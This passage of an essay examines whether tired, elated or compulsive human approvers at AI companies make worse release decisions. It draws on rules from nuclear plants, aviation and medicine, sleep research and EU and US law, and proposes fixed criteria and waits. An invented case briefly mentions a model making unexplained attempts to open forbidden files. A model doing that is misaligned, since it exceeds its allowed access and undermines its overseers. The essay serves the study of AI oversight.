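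NRC's *§ 26.33 Behavioral observation* requires nuclear plants to have trained people look for impairment "from fatigue or any cause", which is broad enough to include someone too elated or distressed to work safely. Workers must also report concerns about each other's fitness. At an AI company, however, the colleagues best placed to notice that an approver is exhausted or elated may be in the same condition.

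Nuclear plants must also assess workers' fatigue after certain accidents and errors, but California's law on frontier AI does not require developers to do the same. The assessment works best when the accident happens during the worker's shift. If a model causes harm three months after its release, an assessment at that point would reveal nothing about how tired the person who approved its release was at the time.

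No trial seems to have compared plants with and without the hour limits, and serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of the years before and after 2008. Drug and alcohol test results are easier to count. According to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026), 1,174 workers failed these tests in 2025, the most in five years. But that figure doesn't show whether the tests prevented any mistakes, and it doesn't measure fatigue.

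### Airlines and fatigue risk management

The American rule for passenger airlines, 14 CFR Part 117, took effect in 2014. It requires pilots to have 10 hours of rest before duty, including the chance to sleep for eight hours without interruption. A crew of two may fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. Their duty period, which begins when they report for work, is limited to between 9 and 14 hours, with the shortest limits for night starts and days with many flights. The nuclear limits, by contrast, are the same at every time of day.

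Part 117 also requires each pilot to affirm before a flight that they are fit for duty. Pilots who are too tired must refuse to fly, and the airline must not let them continue. Airlines that carry only cargo are exempt from Part 117 unless they choose to follow it.

An airline can replace some of the fixed limits with a fatigue risk management system if the regulator approves. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, defines this as a "data-driven means of continuously monitoring and managing fatigue-related safety risks". Jahanpour, Berberian and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive fatigue assessment in operational settings*, explain that these systems usually use mathematical models to predict how tired people will be from their shifts, time on task and body clocks. A model that uses only the roster can't account for a storm, heavy traffic or a bad night at home. Similarly,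 a model that used only an approver's calendar couldn't account for them staying up until two when nothing was scheduled after seven in the evening.

Crews can also stay within a limit on flying time and still sleep badly because their shifts keep moving between day and night. In 2005, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues studied 28 people who worked rotating shifts on Predator drone missions at a Nevada air base (*Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, 2006). Their alertness and performance declined over a shift, whether they worked by day or by night, and nearly 55% potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder. The researchers concluded that limits on flying time had "significant shortcomings" as a safeguard for such crews.

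Tired professionals may, however, compensate by working more slowly. Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, gave 17 controllers a three-minute attention test before, during and after their shifts. Even before a shift, the controllers reacted more slowly than a laboratory group who had been awake for 20 hours. The laboratory group was about 19 years younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. But the controllers rarely missed a signal, and the researchers think the controllers were giving up speed to stay accurate. An approver could also take longer over a safety report, if the launch schedule allows it.

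### Nuclear weapons and trading floors

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who control, guard, maintain or transport nuclear weapons. Officials review their medical and personal records before certifying them, and supervisors then watch for changes that could affect their fitness for duty. A commander can temporarily remove someone from these duties because of alcohol misuse, some medicines or a family crisis. The programme focuses more on general reliability than on short-term factors such as the previous night's sleep.

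Compulsory leave for bank traders is meant mainly to expose deception, though it may also help them rest. In 1996, the Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive jobs away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year. A trader hiding losses usually has to maintain the deception every day, so a replacement may discover it. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, had reportedly taken only four days off in 2007. At an AI company, similar leave would be more useful for exposing an approver's bad habits than for ensuring she was rested on the night of a release.

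### Fewer errors on shorter shifts

Medicine has the best evidence on working hours because researchers have randomly assigned doctors to different schedules. In the United States, pressure for reform began after Libby Zion died in 1984 in a Manhattan hospital, where tired residents (doctors training in a specialty) were treating her. *Finding the elusive balance between reducing fatigue and enhancing education* recounts that the body that accredits American training programmes limited residents to 80 hours a week and 30 hours at a stretch in 2003. In 2011, it cut the longest shift for interns (first-year residents) to 16 hours.

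Christopher Landrigan and colleagues (2004) ran the most influential trial, in two intensive care units in Boston. Interns worked either traditional shifts of about 30 hours or shifts of no more than about 16 hours. The shorter shifts reduced their working week from 77–81 hours to 63, according to *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education*. Doctors followed the interns and recorded mistakes, and reviewers then rated the mistakes without knowing which schedule the intern was on.

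*Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* reports that interns on the traditional schedule slept 5.8 hours less per week and made 35.9% more serious errors. They made 136 errors per 1,000 days of patient care, compared with 100 on the shorter schedule. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common, though the exact ratio is uncertain because these errors were a small part of the total. The review of residents' hours wrongly gives this ratio as the increase in all errors. Diagnosis is the part of an intern's job most like a release review, because both involve working out what an ambiguous result means.

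The trial was too small to show whether patients came to more harm. Barger and colleagues (2006) asked interns across the country to report their shifts and mistakes every month (*Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*). In months with five or more shifts of at least 24 hours, the odds that an intern reported a serious error due to fatigue were 7.5 times as high as in months with none. However, the interns decided for themselves which errors were due to fatigue, and people who have just worked five such shifts are likely to blame tiredness.

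### Longer shifts without measurable harm

Two later trials measured patient outcomes. In one, the FIRST trial, Karl Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to follow the existing rules or use flexible hours for a year. The flexible programmes could ignore the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts, but not the 80-hour weekly limit. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% of those in the flexible group died or had a serious complication, compared with 9.0% in the other group.

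iCOMPARE applied a similar design to 63 programmes in internal medicine. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues (2019) compared the share of older patients who died within 30 days in the trial year with the share in the year before. It went from 12.6% to 12.5% in programmes with flexible hours and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the others. The researchers had decided in advance to call flexible hours "noninferior" if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, and they ruled out anything above 0.93. That still leaves room for as many as nine additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

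The accrediting body had already let interns return to 24-hour shifts in 2017, after the results of FIRST.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials measured different outcomes. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* (2014) warns against treating harmless errors as if they were injuries or deaths, since colleagues catch many mistakes before they reach a patient. Both findings can be true. Suppose tired interns make 36 extra serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, as in Boston, patients stay for five days, and one in 200 of these errors is fatal. That amounts to 180 extra errors and 0.9 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Landrigan's observers would notice the errors, but iCOMPARE could have missed an increase in deaths ten times as large.

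The later trials also changed doctors' sleep much less than the Boston trial did. In a part of iCOMPARE that tracked 398 interns, Mathias Basner and colleagues (2019) found that those with flexible hours slept an average of 6.85 hours a day and the others 7.03. The difference was 11 minutes, compared with about 50 in Boston. Interns with flexible hours lost sleep on long overnight shifts but recovered most of it on other days. Rules may change schedules even less when people ignore them or underreport their hours.

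Shorter shifts also require more handovers, in which one doctor passes patients on to another who knows them less well. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard rules reported handing over a patient with an unresolved problem, compared with 32% of those with flexible hours. The next doctor's limited knowledge of the patient may have cancelled out any benefit of being rested.

Staffing matters as well. The shorter Boston schedule divided the work among four interns instead of three. In a 2020 trial in six children's intensive care units, Landrigan's group again removed shifts of 24 hours or more, but residents on the shorter schedule made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79 on the longer one. They also looked after 8.8 patients each instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this workload. So an AI company that shortened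 its reviewers' shifts without hiring more reviewers or allowing more time for the work might gain nothing.

Other studies are no more consistent. The review of residents' hours describes a British study in which doctors made fewer errors when they worked up to 48 hours a week than when they worked up to 56, but finds the evidence as a whole inconclusive. *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?* reports that after hours were cut, harm or errors rose in some earlier studies, fell in others and did not change in the rest. The trials are stronger evidence that very long shifts cause mistakes than that a general limit on hours protects patients.

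### Are executives covered?

At existing American reactors, the hour limits cover a manager who directs operators on site, but not an executive who does none of the five covered jobs. An executive who can enter the plant's protected area unescorted must still be fit for duty and accept observation. An executive at headquarters without that access, and without a role in the plant's emergency centres, is usually outside the programme. A senior manager who signs a waiver for a tired operator may therefore have worked longer hours than the operator.

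A March 2026 rule goes further for reactors licensed under a new framework, 10 CFR Part 53, by extending fitness-for-duty programmes to people who make decisions about a plant's safety remotely. Under eCFR's *Fitness-for-Duty Programs for Facilities Licensed Under 10 CFR Part 53*, a plant that chooses the new type of programme must tell staff to report for work in a fit "physiological and psychological condition", or inform the plant that they can't. The limits on working hours still don't apply to remote decision-makers, but the rule is probably the closest existing model for one about AI approvers.

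Aviation rules have long covered one kind of employee who authorises operations, the flight dispatcher. A scheduled American passenger flight normally needs a release from a dispatcher, who shares responsibility for it with the captain. Airlines may not normally schedule a dispatcher for more than 10 hours of duty in a row. But dispatchers work in shifts and release many flights a day, and no such limit applies to the executives who decide which routes to fly.

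In medicine, the American limits on working hours cover doctors in training but not the senior doctors responsible for them. The gap between the requirements for subordinates and superiors is widest for nuclear weapons. An officer who would carry out a launch order must be certified as reliable, but the president, who alone can give the order, is not part of the certification programme.

It is practical to start with operators because their hours are easy to count, a replacement is usually available, and a lapse can cause an accident within seconds. Executives tend to have more time to decide and more advisers. But they also have more influence over the rules, so their exemption isn't good evidence that fatigue matters less to their decisions.

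### From the control room to a release decision

Like reactor operators, drone crews and air traffic controllers, supervisors of AI agents watch automated systems for long periods and may have to act quickly, and someone else can often take over at the end of a shift. Limits on hours and the right to hand over when tired would need little change to fit their work.

Deciding whether to release a model resembles these jobs mainly in its stakes and in how hard it is to reverse. A pilot can't undo a take-off, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it but can't undo the harm it has already done. However, release decisions come up only a few times a year, follow weeks of testing and discussion, and seldom have to be made during one particular shift. Resting the approver on the final night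 doesn't help if the people who prepared the evidence were exhausted the week before.

Suppose the head of safety in the invented case worked from 9 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. from Monday to Thursday. The nuclear rule allows a single 14.5-hour day, but two in a row make 29 hours in 48, three more than the limit, and leave only 9.5 hours between shifts instead of the required 10. Under the rule, she would have had to stop work on Tuesday, two days before the decision.

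But suppose she left the office at seven each evening and stayed up until two building things with the model for fun. Her 10-hour working day would be well within every limit, and she could still be sleeping only five hours a night.

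## Can an approver's condition be measured, and should it be?

Companies can measure sleepiness fairly well, but they have no good test for elation or compulsive use. They also can't rely on approvers to notice when their own judgment has got worse. But tests produce false alarms, European law prohibits some of the technology, and managers could use the results to sideline people who object to a release. Recording how long each approver has slept is probably worthwhile, but using software to guess their emotions is not.

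### How well people judge their own condition

The simplest method is to ask approvers whether they feel fit to decide. This works better after a sleepless night, which people usually notice, than after a series of short ones. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*, gave healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights and kept another group awake for three nights. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance worsened throughout the two weeks, until it was as poor as after one or two nights without sleep. But their sleepiness ratings rose at the start and then hardly changed, and people with four hours in bed did not feel significantly sleepier than people with six. The researchers concluded that participants were "largely unaware" of their growing impairment.

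Lapses of attention increased almost in proportion to the total time that people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours at a stretch. The head of safety in the invented case slept five hours a night for four nights, so she was awake for about 19 hours before each of them:

4 × (19 − 15.84) ≈ 12.6 hours

If the relationship holds for her, she would have about as many lapses as someone who had been awake for 28 hours. That person would know how long they had been awake, but she might feel only a little tired.

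The time of day can also affect whether sleepiness ratings reveal lost sleep. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 4.7 on a nine-point scale after four short nights, and was still 4.7 after seven. The increase was clear in the morning but not statistically significant in the evening. An approver who is short of sleep and signs late at night could therefore honestly say that she feels much as she usually does at that hour.

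Not all other experiments show the same plateau. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several in which sleepiness jumped after the first short night and then rose only modestly, and one in which it built up strongly from the second night onwards. Feeling sleepy is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is poor evidence that someone is fit to decide.

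People may not notice a change in their appetite for risk either. In the experiment by Angelina Maric and colleagues (2017) mentioned earlier, people took more financial risks during a week of short nights. According to the University of Zurich's *Chronic Lack of Sleep Increases Risk-Seeking*, 11 of the 14 students did so, yet they rated their own risk-taking the same as when they slept normally. With only 14 participants, all young men, the study can't show how common this is.

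Elation and craving are hard to judge in oneself for a different reason. The economist George Loewenstein argues that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how much a "hot" state such as anger or craving will change what they want, and that people in a hot state underestimate its effect on them and assume their preferences are stable. He calls this the hot-cold empathy gap. *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which smokers predicted how much they would value a cigarette at a later session. Those who were not craving one when they predicted this guessed too low.

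The gap also applies to other people's states. A manager who writes the release rules on a quiet morning may not appreciate how a launch night feels, and may see no need for a safeguard. On launch night, the head of safety would probably attribute her confidence to the test results rather than her mood.

Asking approvers how long they sleep is better than asking how they feel, because people can count hours of sleep even when they can't feel the effect of losing them. But their counts are not very accurate. Diane Lauderdale and colleagues (2008) compared 669 adults' reports of their usual sleep with readings from wrist monitors, and estimated that people who slept five hours overstated it by 1.2 hours on average. A head of safety who sleeps five hours a night might honestly report a little over six, which sounds much less worrying.

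### The developers who felt faster

Rested people can misjudge their own performance too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI.

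AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR no longer thinks they slow developers down. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, but both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. Some of this reluctance might be a sign of dependence, although saving many hours is reason enough to want to keep using a tool.

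The original trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them, even after they finish the work. But it was about speed, and the researchers did not compare tired developers with rested ones, so it can't show that approvers misjudge risk when they are tired or elated.

Knowing about the problem might help. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, and METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. METR suspects that its staff were more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well. If METR's suspicion is right, approvers who learn how poorly people notice sleep loss might trust their own sense of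 alertness less.

### Reaction tests, sleep trackers and schedules

A reaction-time test such as the Psychomotor Vigilance Task is probably the best measure of sleepiness for an office, because it is quick and measures performance instead of relying on people's own ratings. Mathias Basner and Joshua Rubinstein (2011) checked whether a three-minute version could predict how well people search for threats. They kept 36 volunteers awake for 34 hours and tested them every two hours on both the reaction-time test and a simulation of airport luggage screening. When people had more lapses on the reaction-time test, they were worse at telling bags with weapons or explosives from harmless ones.

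Screening luggage resembles a supervisor's work more than an approver's, because the volunteers had to decide quickly about one image after another. A person may also concentrate for three minutes but stop following a two-hour meeting. The test could also miss a change in attitude to risk, since the shift towards larger gains in Venkatraman's 2011 gambling experiment was unrelated to the decline in attention.

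Wrist-worn trackers estimate sleep from movement, so they often mistake lying still for sleeping. When Marino and colleagues (2013) compared wrist monitors with laboratory recordings, the monitors correctly identified 96.5% of the time people spent asleep but only 33% of the time they spent awake in bed. Trackers are therefore more useful for showing when someone went to bed than how well they slept. Newer devices also use heart rate, which helps, but they still measure sleep rather than its effect on a person's decisions.

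A company could also use mathematical models, like those in airlines' fatigue systems, to predict alertness without testing anyone. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* adds people's own ratings of their alertness to the usual factors. *Effect of Sleep and Biobehavioral Patterns on Multidimensional Cognitive Performance* points out that these models draw heavily on experiments with total sleep deprivation, although short nights are more common. This makes the models less suitable for approvers than they could be.

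People also differ in how badly sleep loss affects them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that these differences behave like a lasting trait. The same five-hour nights could leave one approver nearly unaffected and another seriously impaired. A model of the average person's alertness will be wrong about both. To do better, a company would have to learn how each approver responds to losing sleep, which is much more intrusive than looking at a calendar.

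### Cameras and body sensors

The US Army hopes to monitor helicopter pilots continuously and let the aircraft take over some of their work when they are about to make mistakes. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) kept army pilots awake for 34 hours to find out which signals respond to fatigue. Eleven pilots began the study and ten finished it. They wore sensors for brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements while they did laboratory tasks and flew a simulator.

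Pupil size was the most consistent signal, changing significantly with fatigue in all five tasks where the researchers analysed it. Pupils generally shrank as the pilots became more tired. Heart rate changed significantly in only three of the five tasks, and the amount of blinking in two. The memory task is the most interesting for oversight because Kelley and colleagues measured sensitivity separately from threshold. Tired pilots became worse at telling matching items from non-matching ones, but they did not become more or less willing to report a match. In the earlier experiments, too, a loss of sensitivity seemed the more likely result of sleep loss.

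However, a reliable sign of fatigue may not be a reliable sign of bad performance. In a task where pilots named the colour of printed words, their pupils shrank but their accuracy stayed above 90%. In the simulator, tired pilots held their airspeed less accurately on the easier flights and more accurately on the harder ones. The flights were not identical, so fatigue may not explain this pattern, but it could not have been predicted from pupil measurements alone.

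Light also makes pupils shrink, and the brightness of the monitors kept the pilots' pupils small in at least one task. An approver reading a report at her desk would have the same problem, and turning on a lamp would make it worse. Kelley and colleagues did not try to set a level at which someone should stop work, which a company would have to do.

Like people's feelings, body signals can stop reflecting impairment. *Sleep debt* (Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges, 2003) examined brain waves that researchers use as an objective marker of sleepiness. Over 14 short nights, lapses of attention accumulated faster the less time people had in bed, but the brain waves showed no such pattern. The study had usable recordings from only six people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Still, a company that replaced a questionnaire with a brain sensor might spend a lot of money and miss the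 same impairment.

### Can any of these methods detect elation or compulsion?

Reaction tests and sleep trackers were not designed to detect elation, and an elated approver might do unusually well on a test of speed. Other sensors come a little closer. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020) reviews what wearable devices and cameras can reveal about soldiers who work with autonomous machines. It concentrates on stress, workload, fatigue, vigilance and trust rather than elation or craving, but it also covers facial expressions and sweating, which can reflect emotion.

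Sweating and a fast heartbeat mostly show that a person is aroused, and an approver might be aroused because she is delighted, frightened or late for a meeting. Facial expressions are ambiguous too. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. An approver reading a worrying test log might well look angry. Pupils tend to shrink when people are tired and widen when they are aroused, so in someone who is both, the two effects could partly cancel out.

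Researchers still usually measure mood with a questionnaire. Kelley and colleagues used one with their pilots, alongside the sensors. Most people can report whether they feel happy, even if they underestimate how much their mood affects them. But an approver has good reason to be happy when a model does well, and there is no agreed level of happiness above which a person should not decide.

Compulsive use leaves better traces, because an AI company has records of when its staff use its models. A log might show that the head of safety was still giving an agent instructions at two in the morning, but not whether she had meant to stop at eleven, which would distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm or a deadline. She could set a stopping time in advance and check the log against it. That would work as a private tool for someone who wants to change a habit, but if her employer did the checking,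 she could set a later time.

In UNLEASH's *AI psychosis* (2026), an article for human resources managers, the adviser Serena Huang recommends surveys about workload, anxiety and the ability to unplug, because AI usage dashboards don't show these problems. A company could learn from anonymous surveys, for example, that a third of its safety team can't stop working at night, which might give managers a reason to change everyone's schedule. The surveys wouldn't show whether a particular approver was fit to decide on a particular evening.

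### How often would an alarm be right?

The value of a test depends on how common impairment is among the people who take it. Suppose a test catches 80% of impaired people and clears 90% of the others, and a share p of those tested are impaired. Then:

share of alarms that are right = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

If 20% of approvers are impaired, 67% of the alarms are correct. If only 5% are impaired, the share of correct alarms falls to 30%, because there are many more rested approvers for each impaired one, some of whom fail by mistake.

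| Of 1,000 people tested | 20% impaired | 5% impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired and flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Rested but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Impaired but cleared | 40 | 10 |
| Rested and cleared | 720 | 855 |
| Alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |

A supervisor who is never impaired but takes the test on 230 working days a year would fail about 23 times. If three rested approvers each take it before a release, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails. People who get this many false alarms will soon stop taking the test seriously.

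A company could reduce the share of false alarms by testing only people who already have a reason to be tired. If 40% of those who report several short nights are impaired, 84% of the alarms in that group would be correct. But approvers would then have a reason to report more sleep than they had.

Even an imperfect test might prevent many mistakes if impairment were as harmful as in the earlier example, where two approvers were impaired on the same nights and both missed a danger in 3.4% of cases. Suppose one of them takes the test and the company postpones the decision until she passes. About 5% of decisions would then fall on an impaired night, instead of 20%, and both approvers would miss a danger in 1.1% of cases. The company would have to postpone on 24% of nights, and a third of those postponements would be unnecessary.

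With the milder impairment considered earlier, the same test would only reduce the chance that both miss from 0.52% to 0.32%. Whether that justifies testing people depends on how bad a dangerous release would be and whether the company could get the same improvement more easily another way.

### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or way of typing. It does not cover fatigue, which the Act's preamble classes with pain as a physical state rather than an emotion such as happiness or excitement. The preamble gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

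The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, follow the same distinction. A camera that detects an approver's drooping eyelids is therefore outside the ban, but the same camera would usually be illegal if it also inferred that she was elated. The guidelines also exclude software that analyses only written text, because text is not biometric data. A company could therefore search her messages for signs of excitement without breaking the ban, though it would still have to comply with data protection law.

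In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and general monitoring of stress or burnout at work does not qualify. An AI company could argue that an elated approver might release a model that helps someone cause a disaster, so inferring her mood protects lives. But it would have to show that the system was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult when nobody has shown that such systems can identify dangerous elation. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts would decide the final interpretation.

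The ban would seldom matter at the headquarters of the leading American companies, though it could affect their offices in the EU. Data protection law applies more widely, because Britain has kept much the same rules as the EU. Employers need special justification to use information about a person's health, and detailed sleep records will often count as health information. An employer can't easily rely on consent, since employees may feel unable to refuse. The law allows health professionals bound by secrecy to assess whether someone is fit for work. An occupational doctor could hold the data and tell the company only whether an approver should make decisions that day.

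In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers require a medical examination of current staff only if it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces this rule, decides whether a test is a medical examination partly by considering whether it measures how well a person does a task or how their body responds to it. A reaction-time test is therefore less likely to count as one than heart monitoring. The EEOC accepts some regular examinations for jobs that affect public safety, such as firefighting, if they address specific job-related concerns. It is unclear whether approving AI models would count as such a job.

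Managers can raise the subject of an approver's condition without a sensor. Under EEOC guidance, an employer may ask an employee who looks tired whether they are feeling all right.

### The case for measuring

The best argument for measuring an approver's condition is that the alternatives depend on people noticing their own impairment, which they often can't do. The participants who spent six hours in bed a night for two weeks reported their sleepiness honestly but didn't notice how impaired they were, so a rule that let them step aside when they felt unfit would not have helped them.

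A test can also make it easier for a tired approver to stop working. In a company where people take pride in long hours, she may not want to delay a launch because she is tired. If everyone takes the test and she fails it, she can stop without admitting to a weakness or accusing anyone of overworking her.

Without measurement, a company also can't tell whether its approvers make 20% of their decisions after too little sleep or almost none. If it recorded sleep for a year and found that approvers nearly always had seven hours before a decision, it could stop measuring and turn to other problems. An opponent could fairly reply that an anonymous survey would answer this question without testing anyone before a release.

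### The case against

Sleep data can show that someone has a new baby, drinks heavily, is becoming depressed or didn't spend the night at home. An approver might accept a reaction test at work but reasonably object to wearing a tracker in bed, since her employer is responsible for the decision she makes and not for how she spends the night. Keeping the raw records with a doctor or on her own device would address much of this objection, but it wouldn't reassure an approver who doesn't trust the company to keep its promise not to look at the data.

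People who fear the consequences will also try to hide their condition. They can drink coffee before a reaction test, respond slowly on the first day so that later scores look normal, or take off the tracker. Removing any penalty for failing would reduce the temptation, but the approver would still know that her failed test had delayed the launch.

A more serious danger is that managers would use the results to suppress dissent. The people who have studied a problem most closely may be the most tired when they object. If everyone at the Challenger teleconference had taken a fatigue test and Boisjoly had scored poorly, a manager could have blamed fatigue for his inability to quantify his concerns. If a test fails one rested person in ten, repeated testing would soon give an executive who wanted a pretext one to use even against people who weren't tired.

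Most of this danger would go away if a failed test could postpone an approval but never cancel a refusal. An exhausted approver could still block a release, but she could not approve one until she had slept. The company would also have to wait for her instead of replacing her, because otherwise an executive could use a failed test to bring in someone more agreeable before she had voted. Tired people's false alarms would do more harm under this rule, but a false alarm delays a release for a few days, while the damage from a missed problem may be impossible to undo.

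False reassurance is harder to prevent. An approver who passes a reaction test is awake, but she may still be elated, badly informed or under pressure to meet a launch date. Colleagues who see a green tick beside her name may check her reasoning less carefully. Recording the result as "no sign of sleepiness" instead of "fit to decide" would be more accurate, although people in a hurry may read both the same way. Jason Walker, a psychology professor quoted by UNLEASH, says "You cannot police your way to good judgement" and recommends naming in writing an owner for every significant decision. This would clarify who is responsible, but everybody already knew that on the head of safety's launch night.

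### Testing decisions instead of people

A company cares whether its overseers make good decisions, and their condition is only one influence on that. It could check the decisions directly, for instance by planting cases it knows to be unsafe. This would reveal a decline from any cause, including elation and automation bias, without requiring overseers to wear sensors or answer questions about their personal lives. It also avoids the main weakness of measuring condition, which is that tiredness is an unreliable guide to how well someone judges. METR measured performance directly when it timed developers' work and found the gap between their beliefs and their performance.

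However, checking decisions requires a lot of them. Suppose a supervisor misses 20% of unsafe requests when rested and 40% when tired, as in an earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need to see her handle about 80 unsafe requests in each condition. A busy supervisor might get through enough planted requests in a few months, and her mistakes on them would do no harm. But the results would describe her average performance and come too late to warn anyone that she was struggling on a particular night. A short reaction test at the start of a shift would be more useful for that.

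Recording supervisors' sleep and testing their decisions work best together. If a company did both and found that short nights didn't lead to more misses, it would have no reason to keep collecting the sleep data. If short nights did lead to more misses, the company would know roughly how many are too many and could set a limit without monitoring everyone indefinitely.

An approver who decides on four releases a year would need decades to build a comparable record, and most of the models she approved would be safe anyway. Information about her condition may be the only early warning, although the evidence that it predicts judgment is much weaker for her than for a supervisor. A modest version would be to record how many hours each approver has slept over the past few nights and to treat several nights of five hours or less as a reason to wait. In the invented case, this would have raised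 a question about the head of safety's approval at half past eleven, even if she had felt well.

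## What would make approvals less dependent on the approver's condition?

A company can also arrange its decisions so that a tired or elated approver does less damage, whether or not anyone measures her condition. The right arrangement depends on how her condition has affected her judgment. Rest or clearer evidence helps if she has become worse at telling safe releases from unsafe ones, but if her threshold for approval has moved, she needs a standard that she can't change without others noticing. If the same events have affected all the approvers, the company needs someone who wasn't affected by them. Nobody seems to have tested such arrangements on people who approve AI releases, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

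### Criteria written before the results

An approver who decides what counts as serious after seeing the results can lower her standard without noticing. Her standard is harder to lower if the company writes its release criteria before testing starts. In the invented case, the criteria could have required that any unexplained attempt to open forbidden files delay the release until someone traced the cause in the logs. The head of safety could not then have approved the release just by deciding that the test was faulty.

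Some evidence for this comes from hiring. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to judge a man and a woman who had applied to be police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other was better educated. Participants tended to treat whichever strengths the man had as the important ones. The bias disappeared when they committed to criteria before seeing the applicants. The experiment didn't test elation, but an elated approver has the same opportunity to find reasons for the answer she wants.

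Written criteria do little to help an approver who has become less sensitive to warning signs, because someone still has to notice that a result meets the criteria. They don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and a team may train its model to pass the listed tests. Criteria can also be waived, as the O-ring launch constraint was before the Challenger accident, so someone outside the project should decide on exceptions.

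### A wait and a second vote

A second vote a few days later gives excitement time to fade. Even a short delay can change an emotional decision. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel studied people who received an unfairly small offer from another player and could accept it or refuse it and leave both players with nothing. Most refused if they had to answer at once, but most accepted after waiting about ten minutes.

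However, that delay made people less likely to say no. An approver with a justified objection might also give in after a weekend of messages from disappointed colleagues. A company could therefore require a second vote only on approvals, and let a refusal stand until someone produces new evidence.

Recovery from short nights takes longer. Gregory Belenky and colleagues (2003) restricted volunteers' sleep for seven nights and then gave them three nights with eight hours in bed. People who had spent five hours a night in bed showed no recovery in reaction speed. The head of safety would probably be calmer by Monday, but she might still be impaired from lack of sleep.

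Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much longer wait for a different reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, according to the passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait.

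Both waits would postpone one internal approval, the decision to let a new model work on its successors. Nobody would have to make that decision on the night training ends, when the team is likely to be at its most tired and excited. The waits would not postpone a release, because they restrict only how a company uses a model in its own research.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A release review could likewise let the launch date move if safety work is behind. If the date stays fixed, a compulsory wait leaves less time for testing, and people still work the same late nights, only a week earlier.

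A delay also doesn't guarantee that anyone rests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is moving over 100 people to safety work, and that the company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work may well have done more for safety than extra sleep would have, but it could have left some of those people just as tired.

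### Approvers from outside the sprint

A second approver helps most when her bad weeks are unrelated to the first approver's. She could come from another division or organisation, as long as she had no part in the sprint and has enough time to read the evidence.

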